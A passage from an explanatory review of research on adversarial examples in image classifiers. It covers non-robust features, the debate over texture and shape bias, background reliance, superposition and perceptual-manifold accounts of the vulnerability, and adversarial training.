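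As a check, they rebuilt the shifted-label set using a robust network, one trained on attacked images. Small changes hardly affect such a network's answers, so the altered pictures should contain few faint patterns that help predict the new label. The network trained on this set scored 5.8% on ordinary images by their true labels and 65.5% by the shifted labels, so it had mostly learned to link the visible object to the shifted label, as a person would have.

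The results also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. If several networks learn the same faint patterns from similar photographs, a perturbation that changes those patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted-label images. The types that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images. Although five types is a small sample, the explanation predicts this specific relationship.

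"Mean little to people" is slightly too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

### A training set without non-robust features

If the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data, then removing those patterns should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't delete such patterns directly, so they rebuilt each training image x using only what a robust network responds to. They looked for a new image x<sub>r</sub> that minimises

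$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where g gives the activations of the robust network's last layer before the logits. The search started from a different, randomly chosen training image and ran for 1,000 steps. Any pattern left over from the starting image has no connection with the label, so it is useless for training. The rebuilt image kept the label of x.

They then trained ordinary networks on the rebuilt images and attacked them under two ℓ2 limits:

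| How the network was trained | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Training on attacked images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second row is a control, showing that rebuilding the images isn't enough to make a network robust and that it matters where the features come from. The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the data lack the fragile patterns.

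Still, the network in the third row is much less robust than the one that supplied its features, partly because ordinary test photographs differ from the rebuilt pictures. The method also needs a robust network to begin with, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause of the problem than as a solution.

### Leaks, bugs and copied features

The paper led to a published exchange in 2019, in which other researchers reran and extended the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that visible features explained part of the paper's result. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. Random relabelling reduces its correlation with the labels to zero. The attack then moves every picture slightly towards its new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1, a weak signal that a network could still learn from.

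Goh trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only ten robust features. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so leaked visible features account for a substantial part of that result, and a more complex model might find more. With shifted labels, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the feature in the example starts with a correlation of −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. The 43.7% from shifted labels is therefore much stronger evidence than the 63.3% from random labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had designed the shifted-label set partly to deal with this leakage.

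Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images contain no useful pattern at all. The method is to look for a perturbation that fools one network f while leaving other networks trained for the same task correct. It minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

where L is the training loss, t is the wrong label, y is the right one, and f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>10</sub> are the other networks. A pattern that real members of class t share would tend to fool the other networks too, so the second term discourages it. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

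| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives a newly trained network the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on shifted labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Score of the same network by the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they didn't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the target class. They are bugs in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues had argued against. The column for ordinary PGD also shows that the original result depends on how the attack is set up. With Nakkiran's settings, the new network learned more from the visible features than from the faint ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found.

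Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every answer. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability came entirely from overfitting.

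Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant that all adversarial images come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing bugs won't remove them all. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing useful from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. This is a good reply, but the claim it defends is much more modest than the paper's title suggests.

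The formal definition has held up less well than the experiments. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because it gives every dataset non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all natural images but differs on perturbed ones. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction, which adds a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. The definition could count "has ears plus a meaningless pattern" as a useful non-robust feature, although only the ears are useful.

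Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but their experiment rules it out as an explanation. An attack on such a feature would have flipped only the meaningless part, so the ears would have been paired with the wrong label. A network trained on the shifted labels would then have done badly on ordinary images.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might simply be copying the old one. He found that networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data, such as a horse labelled "frog". Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the old network might have linked green backgrounds with frogs and passed this link on through its mistakes. The new network would then label green pictures "frog" and often be right. The team accepts that the new network copies features, which is close to their original claim, but denies that it copies weights, because the experiments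 also work when the two networks have different architectures. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead interpret the perturbations as combinations of useful features that overlap inside the network.

### Texture and shape

A classifier can also depend on patterns that people notice but mostly ignore. For example, people can easily see a green background, but they wouldn't take it as strong evidence of a frog. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known claim of this kind, about convolutional networks (CNNs), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled the original picture "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

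The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, tested people and networks on them, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape in 95.9% of these cases, and ResNet-50's did in 22.1%. The figure was 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the network that labelled the whale with the baseball as a shark.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time and was more robust to most kinds of image distortion. The network's design therefore did not make texture bias unavoidable.

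In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They point out that the transferred "textures" also contained colours and small pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture label an advantage. The people in the 2018 study answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

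More fundamentally, a conflict test shows which cue wins when two disagree, but a network may not need the winning cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, such as the parts of an object, they used a 6 by 6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. These are the shares of the original accuracy that remained:

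| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well with reduced texture but badly when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

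The comparison between columns is uneven. By the team's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds 60 edge segments between neighbouring pieces, none of which belong to the object. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from one change being stronger than the other. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both saw the same altered pictures.

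Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reject the conflict pictures for the simpler reason that many are hard to recognise. They made new pictures that show either a clean shape or a clean texture, and used the network's full list of labels. They scored each answer as 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label. If "clock" ranks fourth for a picture of a clock's shape, the score is 0.25.

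This avoids a serious problem with the older ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at both. On the new pictures, texture made up 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. But Kim and colleagues chose categories that people can easily recognise from one cue alone, and their pictures don't set the cues against each other. The result shows that the network can use shape about as well as texture, but not which cue it would follow in a doctored photograph.

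The early claim that these networks recognise texture and largely ignore shape now looks too strong. There is better evidence that they depend on small, local patterns, and this dependence matters more for pasted objects. Baseball stitching could count as either texture or local shape, since it is both a repeated pattern and a row of small curves.

### Backgrounds and companions

Objects also tend to appear in familiar places. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how much classifiers depend on this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and made two versions of each picture, one with a background from another photograph of the same class and one with a background from a random class.

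Comparing accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds separates the effect of a misleading background from the damage done by cutting and pasting. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. For the least affected network, accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, so cutting and pasting did more damage than the misleading backgrounds.

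Deliberately chosen backgrounds can mislead a network much more often than random ones. Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds on each cut-out object, as an attacker could, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made a network give the background's label. The most effective background from an insect photograph made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Training on randomly mixed backgrounds made networks much less dependent on them, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

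A background or companion object can keep influencing the answer after its own part of the picture has stopped mattering. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran pairs of pictures through a classifier, one with a cue and one without it. At each layer in turn, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matching picture, then let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

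$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x_{\text{without}})}$$

Here z<sub>c</sub> is the logit of the label the network gave the original picture, and z<sub>c</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is that logit after the replacement at layer l. If removing the cue from the picture lowers the logit from 10 to 6, and the replacement lowers it to 7, the score is 0.75.

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Undoing the ball's effect in the doctored whale photograph by editing only the activations where the ball is would therefore require editing them early in the network.

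Models that answer questions about pictures have similar weaknesses. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one on pictures that lacked an object but kept its usual surroundings or the things that usually appear with it. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases. Further training reduced this to about 12% to 23%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading correlations in such models. About a third involved objects that often appear together, such as when a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In another 37%, the model based its answer on the most eye-catching thing in the picture.

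### Which cues could explain a pasted object

Co-occurrence could explain the association between the noodles and the wok, and between the cat and the carton, but not the one between the baseball and the shark, because baseballs presumably seldom appear beside sharks in the training photographs. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search that could find both the odd and the ordinary associations. It looks for features that strongly affect a label, and separates those that are rarely active in photographs of that class from those that are often active there. The search found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer.

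The baseball most likely misleads the network because its stitching resembles a shark's teeth. A network that depends heavily on small details could confuse the two even though a ball and a shark have quite different outlines. The sea probably contributes too, since it is evidence for both the whale and the shark. If it does, the network should answer "great white shark" less often when the same whale and ball are shown on a lawn.

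How much a pasted object stands out could explain why size matters, but not why the network answers "shark" instead of "baseball". The faint patterns in the relabelling experiments are a less likely explanation, since nobody computed the ball's pixels to fool the network. They are still possible, because a natural photograph of a baseball contains whatever faint patterns predict "baseball", and some of these might also support "shark". Blurring the ball slightly would weaken the finest patterns while leaving the stitching visible. If the network still answered "great white shark", the stitching would become a more convincing explanation.

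## Overlapping features and the geometry of classes

Ilyas and colleagues found faint patterns in photographs, but their finding does not explain what happens inside the network when an attacker changes those patterns, or why such a small change is enough. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so many slight changes to other features can add up to a large change in the one that matters. Another is that the set of pictures a network would confidently label "cat" may be so large that every photograph of something else lies close to it.

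### How features interfere

Gorton and Lewis and Stevinson and colleagues both treat a layer's activations h as a sum of features. Each feature i has a direction v<sub>i</sub>, which is the same for every image, and an activation a<sub>i</sub>, which depends on the image:

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Later layers read feature j by taking the dot product of h with v<sub>j</sub>. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

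$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, which is every other feature's activation times its overlap with feature j. If all the directions are at right angles, the overlaps are zero and the reading is exact. But a layer with 512 units has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and ResNet-18 uses a layer of that size to score 1,000 ImageNet labels, so some of the label directions have to overlap.

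The benefits of superposition usually outweigh its drawbacks. Most features are absent from most photographs, so there is little interference, and a network can learn a negative bias that cancels small false readings.

An attacker can exploit the overlap between features. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If an ordinary photograph fully activates three of them, they add 0.3 to the target's reading, which a bias could cancel. If an attacker raises all 50 by 0.2, each contributes only 0.02, but together they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as if the target feature itself were fully present. Changes of the same size but with random signs would typically shift the reading by about 0.14.

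The fast gradient sign method uses the same arithmetic on pixels instead of features. The attacker can exploit it in several layers, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like noise because the features they change may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

### Small networks and ResNet18

To test this, Gorton and Lewis used toy networks whose true features they knew. Each network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Networks stored more features when the features were rarer.

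The attacks changed each input by 10% of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Under an older attack, which the researchers computed directly from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped sharply where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs, presumably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, which leaves an attacker few overlaps to combine.

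Making features rarer changes the data as well as the amount of superposition, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their result, because fewer active features give an attack fewer ways through the network. They also tested the reverse, training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary networks did. In a comparison of two networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary one as in the robust one. The robust networks also often withstood attacks better than would be expected from their amount of superposition, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

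Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure of how many features a network packs into the same space. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild the activations using only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. An autoencoder with this limit should do worse on a network that packs in more features. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, and the researchers couldn't think of any cause other than those networks packing in fewer features.

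Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however its features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues even found signs of more interference in networks whose activations used fewer dimensions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Repeating the ResNet18 measurement on untrained networks would help show how much of the result depends on learned features.

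In the ResNet18 experiments, attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, as expected if features interfere. It rose only to 128 under FGSM, even though FGSM also often fools ordinary networks, so an attack can probably work without activating many extra features. Any unusual image might also activate more features, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

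### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues tried to predict the attack itself. In their artificial task, the input lists the evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore work out the correct label even after an attack. The network compresses the input into fewer numbers than there are classes and then computes a score for each class. They prove that, for a perturbation of limited ℓ2 size, the best way to raise class k's score relative to class j's is

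$$\delta\propto W_e^{T}(w_k-w_j)$$

Here W<sub>e</sub> is the weight matrix that compresses the input, and w<sub>j</sub> and w<sub>k</sub> are the network's readout directions for classes j and k. The attacker needs to move the activations along w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>, and so changes each input in proportion to how far that input's own direction points that way. The changed inputs can include evidence for a class unrelated to j or k.

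Suppose a network stores three classes in two dimensions, with "dog" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0, 1) and "truck" at (0.71, −0.71). An attacker adds a little evidence for "truck" to a picture of a cat:

| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Truck | 0 | −0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The network now classifies the picture as "dog", although the picture still contains more evidence for "cat" than for anything else and the attacker did not change the evidence for either animal. If "truck" were at (0.71, 0.71), adding evidence for it would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so it could not reverse their order. Two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions can therefore have quite different weaknesses.

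In the experiments, PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. It was zero for random directions. Versions with a nonlinear output gave similar figures.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In a linear network, the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so we should expect a high similarity whether or not the classes overlap. The more persuasive experiments change the overlap and measure how the attacks change.

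When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to keep the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct label. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. These results support their conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

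### The same test on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also pushed the picture away from "horse" and towards "ship", two classes not involved in the attack. To see whether overlaps in the final layer explain such side effects, they calculated how far each perturbation pushed towards every uninvolved class and compared the results with the pushes predicted from the overlaps.

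These are the CIFAR-10 results for different widths of the narrow layer. The attack was PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
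| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is very narrow, but hardly at all when it has one dimension per class. The same pattern appeared in other architectures. It also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers used stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The activations then effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

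The last column fits poorly with the superposition account. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy rose much more, so accuracy under attack fell from 20% of clean accuracy to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The figures support that, but they also suggest that overlap between classes in the final layer isn't the cause. Overlaps between features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but nobody has a list of those features to check.

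In a preliminary experiment on earlier layers, the team replaced CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. They used images that CLIP labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In three of the four layers reported, the replacement restored the correct label for only 1% or 2% of the attacked images. The autoencoder's features therefore preserve whatever makes the attack work, so it is at least reasonable to look for interference in them.

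### Why attacks transfer

Superposition offers a more specific explanation of transfer than the idea that networks learn the same faint patterns. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks whose directions differ only by such a rotation have the same best perturbations. An attack on one therefore also works on the other, even though their activations may look completely different.

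The arrangement depends on which features occur together in the data. If two features are often active together, any overlap between them causes frequent errors, so training tends to keep them apart. If features occur independently, many arrangements work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one a network learns.

In the artificial task, the team varied which inputs tended to occur together. When inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights learned different arrangements, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When inputs occurred in linked pairs, attacks transferred 33% of the time. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and attacks transferred 98% of the time. The networks that shared few attacks had the same design and solved the same kind of task equally well,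 so similar training doesn't automatically make attacks transfer.

Real photographs have plenty of this kind of structure. The CIFAR-10 transformers learned similar class overlaps from different starting weights, such as "cat" being relatively close to "dog". But the overlaps were no longer similar when the team started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. These networks classified nearly every CIFAR-10 picture correctly, and their classes were about evenly spaced in an apparently random order. If class overlaps were the main reason for transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. This would be fairly easy to test, and the result would be quite informative because attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks can transfer very well.

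### How many images look like a cat to a network

Salvatore and colleagues study the images that a network accepts instead of the features inside it. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

D is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). To sample this set, the researchers start with random noise and follow the gradient of the log confidence until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this many times, up to a million in some cases, and measure how the resulting images vary.

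Their main measure is the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions of variation. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

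The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50's ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, while the ratio for photographs was about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

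The CLIP experiment used all images whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption. This is a demanding threshold, since real photographs usually score only about 0.3 with a simple caption and white noise scores about 0.25. The participation ratio was still above 135,000, and the samples looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", so we can learn little from this number about how CLIP represents bedrooms. It mainly shows that an optimiser can adjust noise to match almost any caption.

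The comparison with photographs probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people. People would also recognise a cat in a cartoon, in strange colours or behind heavy static, and a set of ordinary photographs contains few such pictures. The set of images people would recognise as cats is therefore larger than the set of photographs, though surely still far smaller than the network's set, because people don't see cats in white noise.

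If a network's confidence varies continuously, an image classified with more than 90% confidence stays above 90% after any small enough change to its pixels. The set of such images therefore technically has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled images spread over those dimensions.

### Why such a set lies close to every image

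To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the network's set with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and sits in an image space of D dimensions. They place its centre at random and calculate its expected squared distance from a random image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2$$

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 arises because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In a dimension where the ellipsoid has no width, the image matches it only by chance, so each such dimension adds 1/6 on average. The other dimensions add to the distance only if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface.

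For CIFAR-10, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. In a simulation that included both terms, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The squared distance between two random images averages 512. A random image is therefore much closer to a set that extends in nearly every direction than to another random image.

The ellipsoid explains the trend but not the tiny size of real perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, but changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it only 1.74. Real networks' sets must lie much closer to photographs than this ellipsoid does, and their dimension alone doesn't explain why.

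The two accounts are compatible because they concern different dimensions. The superposition account attributes adversarial examples to a layer having too few dimensions, while the ellipsoid account attributes them to image space having too many. A network that reduces 3,072 input values to ten scores ignores most of the ways an image can vary, so it can easily accept an enormous range of images.

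### The test on 18 networks

If the size of these sets causes the vulnerability, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from arbitrary images. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the value of 10 for photographs. The squared distance from random noise was close to zero for the sets of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Distances from real photographs were slightly smaller but ranked the networks similarly. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

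In the most robust networks, the sampled images for a few classes looked like the right animal. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and the participation ratios for these classes were only 140, 133 and 80. The network was not trained to produce images or to lower this ratio.

This account improves on older ones that attribute vulnerability to the number of pixels, because networks with the same number of input pixels can differ greatly in robustness. But the evidence is a correlation, and the low dimension could easily be a result of robustness rather than its cause. Training against attacks makes a network keep the same answer when an image changes slightly. The optimiser then has to change a noise image much more to reach 90% confidence, so the result contains more structure and less of the original noise, which lowers the participation ratio.

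The sampling method also links the two measurements. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain nearly pure noise, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A short distance and a high ratio are then largely the same observation, so finding them together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

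Another problem is that the threshold is fixed at 90%, while robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, far less than ordinary networks do. The threshold therefore excludes most real photographs from a robust network's set but includes most of them in an ordinary network's. This could make the robust networks' sets look smaller and more distant than they would if the threshold were set at each network's usual confidence, which would be fairer.

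One of the 18 networks also fits the theory poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43%, but its participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is almost as high as the 3,060 of a network with no robustness. A network can apparently become much more robust before the ratio falls far. A better test of cause and effect would be to train a network to lower the ratio directly, without showing it any attacks, and then measure its robust accuracy.

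### Do networks really mix unrelated concepts?

The superposition account has a different problem: several studies from late 2026 found less mixing of concepts than researchers had expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

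Two more systematic studies followed in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another language model had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several unrelated roles. One of its five authors, Owen Lewis, had argued in 2025 that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

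Both November studies concern language models, so they provide little direct evidence about image classifiers. They also focus on how neurons behave on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But interference attacks add up many small changes, so weak activations that hardly matter in an ordinary sentence could matter a great deal when an attacker aligns thousands of them.

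The number of neurons available for this may also grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons.

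Superposition is possible even when each neuron responds to only one thing. If each of ResNet-18's last 512 neurons detected exactly one thing, the directions for its 1,000 labels would still have to overlap. Many of these overlaps would be sensible, since fur is evidence for both cats and dogs. Neurons can also respond to several things without superposition. Chan (2024) explains in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that this can happen when features are at right angles to one another but their directions don't line up with single neurons.

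Cammarata's essay is more directly relevant to images because it also covers InceptionV1, the network that mistook the whale with the baseball for a shark. Cammarata had helped find a well-known example of superposition in this network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later part of the network uses that combination to recover the car, and attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to flaws in the architecture. When the architecture was improved but the network's size and training data stayed the same, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

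The baseball example fits this view at least as well as it fits superposition. If a network combined features only because they rarely occur together, a shark's mouth could share a detector with almost anything found on land. It seems to share one with stitching, which looks like teeth. This suggests that the network applied one visual pattern too broadly, not that it lacked room for separate detectors.

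The redesigned InceptionV1 would be a good test of both explanations. If mixed neurons make a network fragile, the new version should withstand PGD much better than the original. If it fails just as easily, interpretable neurons are not enough to make a network robust, and any harmful overlaps must be between directions that no single neuron represents.

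## Training on attacked images and how close it brings models to human vision

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it learns and training it to give the right answers anyway. It works whether the weakness comes from faint patterns, overlapping features or the size of the regions that a network assigns to each label, so developers don't have to identify the cause first. It requires more computing, and the trained network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The training also changes what a network responds to, so some researchers hope that robust networks see more as people do.

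### Two optimisations in one

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and J is the training loss for image x with correct label y. The inner maximum is an attack that searches the allowed perturbations of each image for the one that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on those perturbed images. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed perturbation that fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

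Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training loop uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as a stand-in:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of PGD from a random starting point, using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
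3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and the original labels.
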